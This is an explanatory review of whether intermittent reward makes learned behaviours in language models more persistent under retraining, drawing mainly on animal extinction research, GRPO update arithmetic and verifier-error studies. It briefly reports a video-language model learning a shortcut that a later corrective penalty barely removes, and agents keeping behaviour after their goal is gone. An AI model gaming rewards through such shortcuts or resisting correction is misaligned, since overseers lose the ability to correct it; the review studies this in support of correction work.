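# Does sparse or intermittent reward make learned goals more persistent after training?

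## What the question asks

The partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE) is the finding, from research on animal learning, that a response rewarded only some of the time usually lasts longer after rewards end than one rewarded every time. In the simplest case, an experimenter trains two rats to press a lever for food. One rat gets a pellet for every press, the other for only some presses. Once both press steadily, the experimenter switches off the feeder and counts how often each rat keeps pressing. The rat rewarded only sometimes usually presses for longer. *Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, reports that the effect occurs in many species and under many conditions. However, *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which the same subjects experienced both arrangements and the effect reversed.

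Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward, now shapes most large language models, and much of that reward is infrequent. If the rats' pattern carried over, a behavior that a model learned under infrequent reward would be harder to train out later, which would matter to anyone trying to correct a bad one. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle this, in which language models differ only in their reward schedule and the experimenter measures how much further training it takes to change them. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on animals and simulated agents, and from language-model experiments that measured something related. Other conclusions follow from the equations of a learning rule, but nobody has yet checked them on a real model.

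### Basic terms

Reinforcement is a procedure in which the consequence of a response makes that response stronger or more probable. A reinforcement schedule is the rule that decides which responses are rewarded and when. Ratio schedules base rewards on the number of responses, while interval schedules reward the first response after a set period has passed since the last reward. Either kind can be fixed or variable. A fixed ratio of three rewards a rat's third, sixth, ninth and twelfth presses. A variable ratio of three, in an example from the textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction*, rewards the first, fifth, sixth and eighth. Both reward four presses in twelve, but the rat can predict which ones only under the fixed ratio. Continuous reinforcement is a fixed ratio of one. Partial (or intermittent) reinforcement rewards the same correct response on some occasions and not on others.

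Oxford University Press' *Glossary* to a textbook on learning defines extinction as both the procedure of withholding the reward and the decline in responding that follows. An extinguished response often returns after a rest, so the decline does not mean the original learning has been erased. Most theorists now treat extinction as further learning added to the original.

Machine learning brings four more terms. A policy is the mapping from what an agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. The value of a situation is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. Prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, so an empty food tray gives an error of −1 to a rat that counted on a pellet, and −0.5 to a rat that had learned to expect one half the time. Advantage measures how much better an action is than a baseline:

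A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

Here q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s, and v(s) is the average of q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take there.

Language-model training often replaces v(s) with a cruder baseline, the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus that average. If one attempt in four succeeds and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the model. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) centers its analysis on this property.

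### Four kinds of infrequent reward

If a training log shows reward on one attempt in ten, at least four different arrangements could have produced that pattern, and not all of them resemble what happened to the second rat.

The clearest match is reward that is unreliable for the same act. In language-model training this happens when a verifier, the program that checks answers, rejects correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, defines the false-negative rate as the probability of no reward given a correct answer. A rate of 0.5 therefore pays for right answers half the time, which is partial reinforcement in all but name. (The comparison with animals is an inference; the research on verifiers concerns how well models learn.)

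Models seem to tolerate a good deal of missing reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers trained models to write code that passes unit tests, and withheld reward from between 5% and 50% of correct answers. When 5% of wrong answers were also rewarded by mistake, the best average test score was 0.892 with 5% of correct answers unrewarded and 0.896 with 50% unrewarded, though most settings had a single run. The analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. Errors multiply the learning signal by J, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, and as long as J stays above zero, they mainly slow learning without changing where it ends up. In the coding experiment, J falls from 0.90 to 0.45 as the share of unrewarded correct answers rises from 5% to 50%. These results don't show how long the behavior would last if the feedback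 changed.

Machine-learning researchers usually use "sparse reward" to mean reward that comes only at the end of a task. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, for instance, give agents in text puzzles a reward of 1 for leaving a room within the step limit and nothing along the way. Whether this is partial reinforcement depends on whether we count moves or tasks. It looks like a ratio schedule if we count moves, since most moves earn nothing, but it is continuous if we count tasks, since an agent that leaves in time is always rewarded.

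Psychologists face the same choice of unit. In an experiment by Kruse and Overmier that Lowe and colleagues describe, rats had to make ten correct presses before food could arrive. The experimenters called the schedule continuous when food followed every set of ten, even though nine presses out of ten produced nothing. For language models, the training rule suggests using the whole attempt as the unit, because GRPO with an outcome reward gives each attempt a single advantage. By that measure, a dependable reward at the end of each attempt is continuous reinforcement.

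Delayed reward differs from both sparse and intermittent reward, though *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that the literature often confuses it with sparse reward. In a standard test, an agent must pick up a key and, much later, use it on a door with a reward behind it. Picking up the key may lead to the reward every time, in which case the reward is delayed but the reinforcement isn't partial. The difficulty is working out which of the many acts before the reward deserves the credit, and methods that favor recent acts will tend to credit the wrong ones.

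Finally, a low success rate means that the agent seldom does the right thing. Every success is rewarded, and the failures are different acts that should get no reward. Rarity here mostly affects whether the agent learns the behavior at all. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict this before training by counting the groups in which at least one attempt would use the rare correct action and succeed. With about 35 such groups over a whole run, the model had even odds of learning the behavior. According to the same survey, how low a success rate a learning method can cope with in general is still an open question.

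A low success rate resembles partial reinforcement in one respect. An agent that cannot tell its good attempts from its bad ones is, as far as it can tell, doing the same thing each time and only sometimes being rewarded. If the response of interest is "try again after a failure", hard problems reward that response only intermittently, even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

Another difference is that the rat sees the empty tray, while a language model ordinarily does not see its reward. The training program computes the reward after the attempt is over and uses it to adjust the weights. A verifier's false negative therefore doesn't appear in anything the model reads, though a failed tool call or a broken test does. Some explanations of the animal effect depend on the animal remembering unrewarded trials when the next reward comes. Those explanations don't apply to the noisy verifier,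 which is otherwise the closest match to the rat's schedule.

### Four ways feedback can change

The classic test of persistence in animal experiments is to stop delivering food and see how long the behavior continues, but people who retrain a model rarely just remove the reward. They may reward a different behavior or penalize the old one, or they may stop training and deploy the model as it is.

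*Resistance to Extinction* suggests thinking of ordinary extinction as a mild punishment, because an animal is repeatedly disappointed when reward stops. The comparison holds for any learner that carries an expectation of reward from one trial to the next. It fails for a GRPO learner when no attempt earns any reward, because every advantage is then zero and the reward signal no longer pushes the policy in any direction. This follows from the GRPO update rule, so "how long does the behavior last once reward stops?" can be a poor question to ask about such a model.

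Moving the reward to another behavior gives the learner something to strengthen. Psychologists do this with omission training, in which the animal earns its reward by withholding the old response. A related procedure delivers the reward whether or not the animal responds. Both normally reduce the old response more slowly than plain extinction, but seem to be about as effective in the long run. For a GRPO learner, moving the reward may well work faster than extinction, because as soon as one attempt in a group finds the newly rewarded behavior, the attempts that stuck to the old one score below the group's average and become less likely.

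Punishment attaches an unpleasant consequence to the old response. Its counterpart in machine learning is a negative reward or a penalty term. A penalty works even when no attempt has found anything better, as long as some attempts incur it and others don't.

Most deployed models have frozen weights once training ends. Extinction in an animal is learning from missing rewards. A model with frozen weights does not learn this way, so its policy stays the same however often it fails. But the policy takes the context as input, and the context can include a record of earlier failures. A frozen model can therefore give up on something that has stopped working, but only through state inference, which means working out from recent events which hidden situation it is in.

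Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured this in small language models that they had trained from scratch, before any reinforcement learning. In their puzzles a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, works 80% of the time in the ordinary world and never in a changed one, where a different tool does the job. A single failure is therefore ambiguous. If 5% of chests have changed, the probability of a changed chest after k failures is

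π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

where 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails by bad luck. The formula gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. The models, having learned from games in which a player followed this rule, put 22% of their bet on the other tool after one failure and 56% after two. No weight changed while they did so, and at the next chest the count starts again from nothing.

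The same formula can produce an effect very like the PREE. If a working key fails 50% of the time instead of 20%, two failures raise the probability of a changed chest to only 17%, and it takes five failures instead of two to push it past 50%. A model that had learned to expect this failure rate in training would keep trying the key for longer, even with its weights frozen. I calculated this result from the formula, and the puzzles didn't test it, because a working key was 80% reliable in all of them.

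### Two senses of persistence

Persistence within an episode is the tendency to keep pursuing a goal through failure while the weights stay fixed. Resistance to retraining is the amount of further training, under changed feedback, needed to alter a learned behavior. A model can have one without the other. For example, it might keep retrying a broken tool throughout an episode, yet lose that tendency after a short round of retraining. A model that drops a failing plan after one error might also keep that flexible habit through thousands of updates. The rat experiment cannot separate the two properties because rats keep learning during extinction, so their presses reflect both what they infer about the feeder and what they are unlearning.

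The online essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* makes an argument about the first sense. Many training environments contain no user to whom a stuck model could report. A model that stops and says it is stuck never gets a reward there, so training can only reinforce continuing, and the model may generalize this to never stopping. The essay doesn't test this argument experimentally, but it is plausible, and it complicates the search for an effect of the reward schedule. Even if reward in such an environment were perfectly reliable, a model could become persistent because stopping is never rewarded. A stubborn agent is therefore weak evidence that intermittent reward made it stubborn.

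*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) gives an example of resistance to retraining. Models that answer questions about videos can learn a shortcut that bypasses what the video shows. The researchers resumed training with a corrective penalty from three checkpoints, each for the same number of steps. The penalty brought their index of the shortcut down to 0.60 when applied before the shortcut appeared, but left the index at around 0.78 to 0.88 when applied after the shortcut was established. The same correction can therefore be much less effective against an established behavior. However, the test compared earlier and later correction and did not vary how reliably the same act was rewarded.

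Finally, a behavior can persist without the goal that produced it. A rat that keeps pressing a lever may still want the food, or it may just be pressing. Psychologists test this by making the food repellent, for instance by pairing it with illness, and seeing whether the rat still presses. If it stops, it was pressing for the food. Language agents can fail a similar test. In experiments for *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced an agent's task and measured how much it kept taking actions suited to the old one. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased this carry-over in all three test environments, while adding altered versions of the task to the training reduced it. In these experiments, the old responses persisted after their goal was gone. Most of the animal research also counts responses, and a longer run of lever presses does not by itself show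 that the rat's goal has become harder to change.

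## Animal experiments on intermittent reward and extinction

The PREE puzzled early researchers because it seemed to contradict the basic idea of reinforcement. Hilton (1967) describes the traditional view that each reward strengthens a response and each missing reward weakens it. On that view, a rat that earns food for only half its presses should have a weaker habit than a rat that earns food for every press, and should stop pressing sooner when the food ends.

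B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who developed the lever-pressing experiment, at first gave rats either a pellet for every press or no pellets at all. According to *Schedules of Reinforcement* (2015), he then tried rewarding only the first press made at least a minute after the last pellet, and was amazed that the number of presses went up. He next used fixed-ratio schedules, in sessions that sometimes ran for 24 hours. The two kinds of schedule produced very different patterns of pressing. By 1938 Skinner was also reporting that rats pressed for longer in extinction after intermittent reward. Intermittent reward thus affects both how fast an animal responds while rewards continue and how long it keeps responding after they stop, which makes the second effect harder to measure.

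### The standard experiment

The usual design is the two-rat comparison with a group of animals in place of each rat. Experimenters assign animals to the two kinds of training at random, so a reliable difference in extinction must come from the training. However, any of several differences between the two kinds of training could be the cause.

Most of these experiments use a lever box or a runway. In a lever box, the rat can press whenever it likes, and the researcher counts the presses. In a runway, the researcher places the rat at one end of an alley, times its run to a food cup at the other end, and removes it until the next trial. The runway gives the researcher more control because the rat can't change the number or order of trials by working faster.

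The effect also occurs in people. In 1939 Lloyd Humphreys conditioned people to blink at a signal by following it with a puff of air to the eye. Some people received the puff on every trial, and others on a random half of the trials. After the puffs stopped, those who had received them on only half the trials kept blinking at the signal for longer.

In 1950 William Jenkins and Julian Stanley reviewed the existing studies. Van Fleet (1963) quotes their conclusion that, other things being equal, resistance to extinction is greater after partial than after continuous reinforcement. This conclusion applied only when researchers measured the strength of the behavior in single responses. Suppose one rat has learned that every four presses earn a pellet, and another that every press does. In extinction, the first rat makes 200 presses and the second makes 100. The first has pressed twice as often,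 but it has done what used to earn a pellet only 50 times, compared with 100 for the second. Whether the first rat is more persistent therefore depends on whether its unit of behavior is one press or a set of four.

### Measures of persistence

Researchers also have to decide when an animal has stopped responding. They commonly set a criterion, such as a certain number of minutes without a response, and record how many responses the animal makes before reaching it, or how long it takes. The two measures can rank animals differently. A rat that presses rapidly and then quits may make more responses than a rat that presses once every ten minutes all afternoon, but reach the criterion sooner.

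Davidson and Walker (1970), in *Resistance to extinction as a function of acquisition and extinction schedules*, compared three measures of persistence in a lever-press experiment. They trained thirty rats to press a bar for water. Some rats got water for every press, and the others got it for the first press after each 45-second interval. For extinction, the researchers either stopped the water entirely, gave it only if the rat refrained from pressing, or gave it every 45 seconds whatever the rat did. The six combinations of training and extinction averaged five rats each. Every rat continued until it had gone 15 minutes without pressing, and the researchers recorded how many times it pressed, how long it took and its rate of pressing. They concluded that many findings from extinction studies would depend on which of these was measured.

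A strict criterion makes the problem worse. *Resistance to Extinction* notes that responding usually falls steeply at the start of extinction and then more and more slowly. Much of the time before a rat reaches the criterion may therefore contain only a few scattered presses. Under a 15-minute rule, a single press 14 minutes after the previous one restarts the clock, which adds 14 minutes to the rat's time but only one press to its count.

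Another choice is whether to compare the groups' responding directly or as a proportion of where each group started. This matters most when the training schedules have produced different rates of responding, as Skinner's did. Take two imaginary groups of rats, with these average numbers of presses per session:

| Session | Partial group | Continuous group | Partial, % of last training session | Continuous, % of last training session |
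|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last training session | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Extinction 1 | 40 | 16 | 50 | 80 |
| Extinction 2 | 20 | 12 | 25 | 60 |
| Extinction 3 | 10 | 8 | 12.5 | 40 |

The partial group presses more than the continuous group in every extinction session, with a total of 70 presses to 36. By number of presses, these rats show a partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE). But the partial group's responding falls by half in the first session, while the continuous group's doesn't fall that far until the third. As a proportion of the starting rate, responding is more persistent in the continuous group, which is the reverse of a PREE.

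The total is better for predicting how many more unwanted presses there will be. The proportion is better for measuring how quickly the loss of reward changes an animal's earlier behavior, but it counts a fall from 80 presses to 40 as the same amount of change as a fall from 20 to 10, which may not be right. In some of the experiments where the PREE disappears or reverses, that result depends on which measure is used. The choice matters least when both groups end training at the same level of responding, because both measures then rank the groups the same way.

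### Equal trials or equal rewards

Even with an agreed measure, researchers cannot match the two groups in every respect. If each group has 100 trials and the partial group earns food on half of them, the partial group gets 50 rewards and the continuous group gets 100. Researchers can equalize the rewards by giving the partial group 200 trials, but then that group gets twice as much practice. Either way, only the partial group experiences unrewarded trials, which is the difference the experiment is meant to study.

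*Resistance to Extinction* describes a paradox of continuous reinforcement, in which larger rewards lead to faster extinction and more rewarded trials seem to do the same. So when continuously and partially rewarded groups have equal numbers of trials, the continuous group might stop responding sooner partly because it has had more rewards. The partial group's unrewarded trials would then explain only some of the difference.

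Morris and Capaldi (1979), in *Extinction responding following partial reinforcement*, tried to isolate the effect of the number of rewards. They trained four groups of ten rats in a runway about two meters long. All the rats were on partial reinforcement, so the experiment compares versions of partial training, not partial with continuous training. On odd-numbered days, each rat had one trial with a one-pellet reward, then one with no reward. On even-numbered days, it had two of each. Depending on its group, the rat then had either one or three more rewarded trials, with either one or twenty pellets on each. On an unrewarded trial, the rat spent 30 seconds in the goal area with no food.

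Training lasted 18 days. The schedules add up to 27 unrewarded trials for every rat, with 45 rewarded trials for the rats given one further reward a day and 81 for those given three. The number of unrewarded trials before each return of reward was also the same for every group. Earlier studies had usually let these quantities vary together. Raising the percentage of rewarded trials, for example, also shortened the runs of unrewarded ones, and Capaldi had argued that the length of those runs was what mattered.

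By the end of training, the groups' running speeds did not differ reliably, which avoids the problem of unequal starting points. Morris and Capaldi then gave each rat ten trials without food on each of two days. The groups differed little on the first day. On the second day, three of the groups slowed a great deal, while the rats that had received a single twenty-pellet reward at the end of each day's training hardly slowed. Overall, the rats that had earned more rewards were less persistent. Most of this difference came from the groups with large rewards, and the difference between the two groups with one-pellet rewards was too small to be reliable.

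Morris and Capaldi concluded that the number of rewards affects extinction independently of the number and arrangement of unrewarded trials. That seems right within limits, but adding rewarded trials while keeping the unrewarded ones at 27 also raised the total number of trials from 72 to 108 and the proportion rewarded from 62.5% to 75%. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of the number of rewards from the effects of their frequency or the amount of practice. It does show that two partial schedules with the same number of unrewarded trials can produce different persistence, so knowing that reinforcement was partial is not enough to predict how long a behavior will last.

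### The time between rewards

Recent work on mice makes it even harder to match groups. If trials come at a steady pace, leaving out some rewards also lengthens the time between those that remain. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, reports on experiments showing that this time strongly affects how much an animal learns from each reward. Dennis Burke, Annie Taylor and colleagues published the experiments in *Nature Neuroscience* as *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*.

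Thirsty mice heard a tone and then received sugar water, and they learned to lick the spout as soon as the tone played. Some mice had a tone and reward every 60 seconds, and others every 600 seconds. The mice with the longer gap needed about a tenth as many trials to learn, so both groups took about the same total time. Learning per reward therefore increased in proportion to the time between rewards. Measurements of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from rewards, followed the same rule. So did the behavior of mice that learned to freeze at a tone before a mild shock. The rule tended to break down at extreme intervals, such as an hour between rewards.

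In one version, the tone came every 60 seconds but the sugar water followed it only 10% to 50% of the time. At 10%, the average gap between rewards was 600 seconds. These mice needed far fewer rewards to develop a dopamine response to the tone than mice that got sugar water every time.

These experiments concern acquisition, meaning how quickly an animal learns, and they do not show that what the mice learned was more persistent. They do bear on how to set up a fair test of persistence. Suppose that two groups of mice have 100 trials each, a minute apart, and one group gets a reward on half of them. If the rule holds, each of that group's 50 rewards teaches about twice as much as each of the other group's 100, and the two groups learn about the same amount overall. If the researcher instead extends the partial group's training until it too has had 100 rewards, that group will have learned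 roughly twice as much. Equalizing the rewards, which looks like the fairer comparison, could therefore give the partial group a head start. (This is a deduction from the rule, and lever pressing may not follow the same one.)

### Continuous reward before extinction

A simple explanation of the PREE is that animals trained on a partial schedule take longer to notice that the food has stopped. Two experiments from 1962 tested this by adding a stage to the standard design. Herbert Jenkins worked with pigeons, and Theios (1962), in *The partial reinforcement effect sustained through blocks of continuous reinforcement*, worked with rats. Both trained some animals with partial reinforcement and others with continuous reinforcement, then rewarded all of them on every trial for a while before starting extinction.

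By then both groups were used to dependable reward, and the change to no reward was equally abrupt for both, but the animals with a history of partial reinforcement still lasted longer. If persistence depended only on how closely extinction resembled the most recent training, the two groups should have stopped at about the same time, so some effect of the earlier training must have survived the return to reliable reward.

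In *Perseveration of the partial reinforcement effect in extinction with rats*, Calef, Choban and colleagues trained ten rats with partial reinforcement in a straight alley and ten with continuous reinforcement. All twenty then went through extinction, continuous reward, extinction, continuous reward and a final extinction. The difference between the groups persisted through two phases of extinction and two stages of continuous reward. The experiment is small, but the result is hard to explain if each new stage simply replaces what the animal learned in the one before.

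The continuous block does reduce persistence somewhat. Morris and Capaldi cite several studies, including Theios's, in which animals that had both partial and continuous training were less persistent than animals that had only partial training, regardless of which type came first. They attribute this to the additional rewards in the continuous block, which they say reduce persistence whenever they come. The two findings are consistent if continuous reward after partial training shrinks the PREE without eliminating it.

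The order of the blocks may also matter. Husband's *The Effect of partial reinforcement before and after continuous reinforcement* reports that Sutherland, Mackintosh and Wolfe found in 1965 that animals were more persistent when the continuous block came after the partial block than when it came before. Husband points out that their analysis did not adjust for the groups' different levels of performance at the end of training. These unequal starting points make the finding about order less secure than the finding that the effect survives.

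In a similar study with children, Dubanoski and Weiner (1978) gave 112 second- and third-graders two blocks of training, followed by extinction. Each block used either partial or continuous reinforcement, and the study tested all four combinations. The children with two partial blocks were the most persistent, and those with two continuous blocks were the least.

In rats and pigeons, a period of consistent reward did not cancel the effects of the intermittent reward that came before it. Of the classic experiments, those that added this period are the most relevant to training a model with an unreliable verifier, because they resemble fixing the verifier partway through.

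### A delay before extinction

The PREE also weakens as time passes after training. In the experiments reported in *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022), it was significantly smaller when there was a delay between training and extinction. Rats had learned that a signal meant food was coming, and the researchers measured how active they were around the food tray during the signal. This was Pavlovian conditioning, in which the food arrives whatever the animal does.

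The researchers had set out to confirm a related 2007 finding by Robert Rescorla. He reported that when a partial schedule reduced how much an animal responded during training, responding recovered after a delay, much as an extinguished response does. The 2022 experiments did not reproduce that recovery, but they did find the weaker PREE. The researchers concluded that time makes it harder for an animal to retrieve memories of going unrewarded.

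If they are right, two effects of a rest that look contradictory have the same cause: the memory of missing rewards becomes harder to retrieve, while the memory of the rewards themselves holds up better. An extinguished response returns because the animal is less able to recall that the food had stopped, whereas a partially reinforced response becomes less persistent because the animal is less able to recall that food had often been missing during training.

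This finding also limits what the classic results can show, because an experiment that begins extinction soon after training may measure the effect near its strongest and so overstate how persistent the behavior will be weeks later. It's less clear how far the finding extends to lever pressing and running. Hilton noted in the 1960s that evidence was accumulating for treating Pavlovian conditioning separately from procedures in which the animal has to earn its reward, though researchers had tended to group the two together.

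### Persistence and the strength of learning

The PREE does not by itself show that intermittent reward produces stronger learning. Researchers once hoped to use persistence in extinction to measure the strength of a response, but Baum and Bell (2021), in *Resistance to extinction versus extinction as discrimination*, explain that this idea fell out of favor in the 1960s because of the PREE. If strength comes from reward, it made little sense for the less reliably rewarded response to be stronger. Researchers proposed instead that animals persist after intermittent reward because it resembles extinction more closely than continuous reward does. The idea that persistence measures strength has since been revived, but persistence and strength are still not interchangeable.

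An animal that stops responding early may still have kept as much of what it learned as one that persists. *Resistance to Extinction* points out that animals usually relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it, and a rat that quits after 30 presses may relearn just as quickly as one that quits after 300. A researcher would have to bring the food back and compare how quickly the two rats recover to find out, but the standard experiment ends before that point.

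The standard experiment also gives the rat no other way to earn food once the feeder is off, so a rat that keeps pressing loses only the effort. A rat that is slow to stop pressing when nothing else earns food might still switch quickly once another response does.

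## Experiments in which the effect disappears or reverses

The PREE is much less dependable in within-subject designs than in the classic comparisons between groups. In within-subject designs, each subject is trained on both schedules, with a separate signal for each. Some of these experiments produce an ordinary PREE, but others produce a reversed one, in which the more reliably rewarded response lasts longer. Lowe and colleagues quote a description of these conflicting results as the "outstanding difficulty" for theories of the effect.

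### One subject with two schedules

Kruse and Overmier trained rats with two sounds, a clicker and a tone. Each trial began with one of the sounds, and three seconds later a lever appeared on each side of the food tray. One lever was correct after the clicker and the other after the tone. Ten correct presses always earned food after one sound, but only half the time after the other. When the food stopped, the rats kept choosing the correct lever for longer after the sound that had signaled unreliable food, which is the ordinary PREE.

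Svartdal gave people a similar task. A red or green signal appeared on a computer screen, followed by a sequence of two button presses, and the person had to answer with the opposite sequence. The reward, a message that the answer was correct, came more reliably after one color than the other. Once the messages stopped, people kept following the rule longer after the color that had brought more reliable feedback.

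One experiment used rats and the other people, but Lowe and colleagues point out that both species have produced both results. The tasks also differed. The rats had a separate correct lever for each sound, while the people applied a single rule after both colors. Lowe and colleagues built a neural model in which this difference is enough to produce both outcomes.

Svartdal also ran a between-subject version, in which each person had only one of the schedules, and found the ordinary PREE. According to Svartdal's modulation hypothesis, alternating the schedules makes the partially rewarded response less persistent than it would be alone and the continuously rewarded response more persistent. Suppose that people with only one schedule keep responding for 20 trials without reward after partial reward and 10 after continuous reward. If alternation averaged the two, both responses might last 15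 trials, and the PREE would disappear. For the PREE to reverse, the continuously rewarded response would have to last longer, perhaps 18 trials compared with 12 for the partially rewarded one. The hypothesis describes this reversal but doesn't explain it, and Lowe and colleagues note that the mechanism is unclear.

Alternating schedules do not always reverse the effect. In *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell cite a 1999 report by Rescorla of an ordinary partial reinforcement extinction effect in an entirely within-subject design. They say this result runs counter to the leading explanations.

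The effect can also survive when the same person experiences the two schedules on different days. In *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance*, five adults pressed buttons for points on two visits. On one visit every press earned points, and on the other points came on a variable-interval schedule averaging ten seconds. Most persisted longer after the variable-interval visit. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result fits the idea that mixing the schedules matters more than using the same subject for both.

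### Behavioral momentum

Behavioral momentum theory predicts the opposite of the PREE: richer reward makes behavior harder to disrupt. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, compare a steady response to a moving object, with response rate as its velocity and resistance to disruption as its mass. In their account, response rate depends mainly on how responding produces reward, while resistance depends mainly on how much reward arrives in the presence of a signal, whatever produces it.

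In a typical experiment, Nevin trained hungry pigeons to peck a key while two signals alternated. Pecking earned about 60 rewards an hour during one signal and 20 during the other. Nevin then gave the birds free food in the breaks between signals, which reduced pecking during both. Relative to its starting rate, pecking always fell less during the signal with richer reward. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of pecking against free food was −0.10 during the richer signal and −0.15 during the leaner one.

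Feeding pigeons before a session and stopping their rewards altogether both gave the same ordering, as did punishing pecks with shocks. Results were less consistent when researchers disrupted responding with drugs or by changing the food supply during the signals themselves. Nevin and Grace summarize the main pattern with a power law:

m₁ / m₂ = (r₁ / r₂)ᵇ

Here m₁ and m₂ are the resistance to change during two signals, r₁ and r₂ are the rates of reward, and b is about 0.35. Tripling the rate of reward therefore makes responding about 1.5 times as resistant to change, although results vary a good deal between experiments.

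Further experiments separated resistance from response rate. In one, Nevin and colleagues rewarded pigeons for pecking on the same schedule during two signals, but added free food during one of them. The birds pecked more slowly during that signal, yet their pecking was more resistant to prefeeding and extinction. Other researchers found similar results in adults with intellectual disabilities sorting objects while a television distracted them, and in students typing with a puzzle book nearby.

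In another experiment, pigeons earned 15 rewards an hour by pecking a right-hand key. When they could also earn 45 an hour from a left-hand key during the same signal, their right-hand pecking became about as resistant to disruption as when the right-hand key supplied all 60. Rewarding an alternative can therefore make the original response less frequent but harder to disrupt, which is a problem for anyone trying to replace an unwanted behavior by rewarding a better one in the same setting.

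These experiments mostly compare richer with leaner variable-interval schedules, so reward is intermittent in both conditions. Their results contradict the broader idea that less frequent reward always makes behavior more persistent, but they do not directly test whether continuous reinforcement produces more persistence than partial reinforcement.

To accommodate the PREE, Nevin and Grace add generalization decrement, which is the loss of responding that occurs when a situation no longer resembles training. Extinction disconnects the response from reward, but it also removes the food itself, and the absence of food is a bigger change for an animal that used to get it often. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* gives an equation for extinction that also allows for rewards from an alternative response. Without those rewards, it reduces to:

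log₁₀(Bₜ / B₀) = −t(c + dr) / √r

B₀ is the rate of responding before extinction, Bₜ is the rate at time t, and r is the rate of reward during training. The constant c is the effect of disconnecting response from reward, and d scales the effect of removing the food. A higher rate of reward during training both strengthens the behavior, through √r, and makes extinction more disruptive, through dr.

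The equation can therefore predict an effect in either direction. The figures here use illustrative values, c = 1 and d = 0.001, with r in rewards per hour and t in sessions. After five sessions of extinction, responding would be at 21% of its starting rate if training had given 60 rewards an hour, but only 7% if it had given 20, so the richer reward produces more persistence. At much higher rates the effect reverses. Responding would be at 40% of its starting rate after training with 4,000 rewards an hour and 46% after training with 2,000, so halving the reward produces a PREE.

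For any values of c and d, resistance peaks when r equals c/d, which is 1,000 rewards an hour in this example. The leaner of two schedules produces more persistence only when the product of the two reward rates exceeds (c/d)². Momentum theory can therefore fit both the pigeon experiments and the PREE. However, finding a PREE is weak support for the equation unless researchers fixed c and d beforehand, since different values could have fit the opposite result.

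An experiment on pigeons, *Resistance to extinction, generalization decrement, and conditioned reinforcement*, tested generalization decrement more directly. During extinction, the feeder and its light kept operating for some birds but supplied no food. Those birds pecked for longer than birds whose feeder stayed off. This fits the idea that extinction disrupts pecking partly by changing the birds' surroundings, but the light may instead have become rewarding through its association with food.

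In the same experiment, pigeons also persisted longer during a signal for eight seconds of access to food than during one for two seconds. In *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, Costa, da Silva and colleagues (2025) disrupted people's responding on a computer task by requiring more force. In two experiments, larger rewards did not make responding more resistant to this disruption, so momentum results based on the amount of reward may be less general than the pigeon data suggest.

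### Time without reward or number of missed rewards

Some disagreements about the direction of the effect come from the unit of measurement. Shull and Grimes (2006), in *Resistance to extinction following variable-interval reinforcement*, trained rats to poke a lighted key with their noses for food. The schedules ranged from an average of one pellet every 15 seconds to one every 16 minutes. After 20 daily sessions on a schedule, the rats had a session with no food.

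Responding declined more slowly, relative to its starting rate, after the leaner schedules, much as in the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE). But 16 minutes without food meant one missed pellet on the leanest schedule and 64 on the richest. When Shull and Grimes measured extinction by the number of missed pellets instead of by time, the relation reversed, and rats on richer schedules were more persistent.

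Suppose a rat on the leanest schedule takes 48 minutes to fall to half its starting response rate, while a rat on the richest takes 12. The first rat has lasted four times as long but has missed only 3 expected pellets, compared with 48 for the second. Elapsed time is the useful measure for predicting how long an unwanted behavior will last, while the number of missed rewards better measures how much contrary evidence it takes to change the behavior.

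Even measured in ordinary time, these rats differed from Nevin's pigeons, which persisted longer during the signal for richer reward. The pigeons met both schedules in the same session, while Shull and Grimes trained each schedule separately. Svartdal's results reversed in the same way when people went from one schedule to two. In a second rat experiment that also compared conditions in separate blocks of sessions, rats were more persistent after four-pellet rewards than after one-pellet rewards. Separate training therefore doesn't guarantee that leaner reward will produce more persistence, especially when the rewards differ in amount of food.

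### Mice that show no effect

Two recent sets of experiments on mice found no partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE). Cazares (2025), in *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, paired a tone with a mild foot shock and measured how much mice froze when they heard the tone. In the first experiment, all the mice received three shocks a day for two days. One group heard three tones a day, each with a shock, and the other heard six, only half of them with a shock. Over the next three days, both groups heard 12 tones a day without shocks. Freezing declined at similar rates in the two groups, whether the tones lasted 10 or 25 seconds.

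Cazares then changed the design in several ways to see whether a PREE would appear:

| Change | Result during extinction |
|---|---|
| Twice as many tones and shocks | No difference between the groups |
| A weaker shock, and an added group with shocks on only 10% of tones | No overall difference, though freezing fell more steeply on the second day in the 50% group than in the 100% group |
| One day of training instead of two | No difference |
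| A session of 20 tones without shocks between the two training days | No effect of the schedule, and less freezing overall after the extra session |

The extra session in the last row reduced freezing, but it should have increased persistence if experience of missing shocks produces the PREE.

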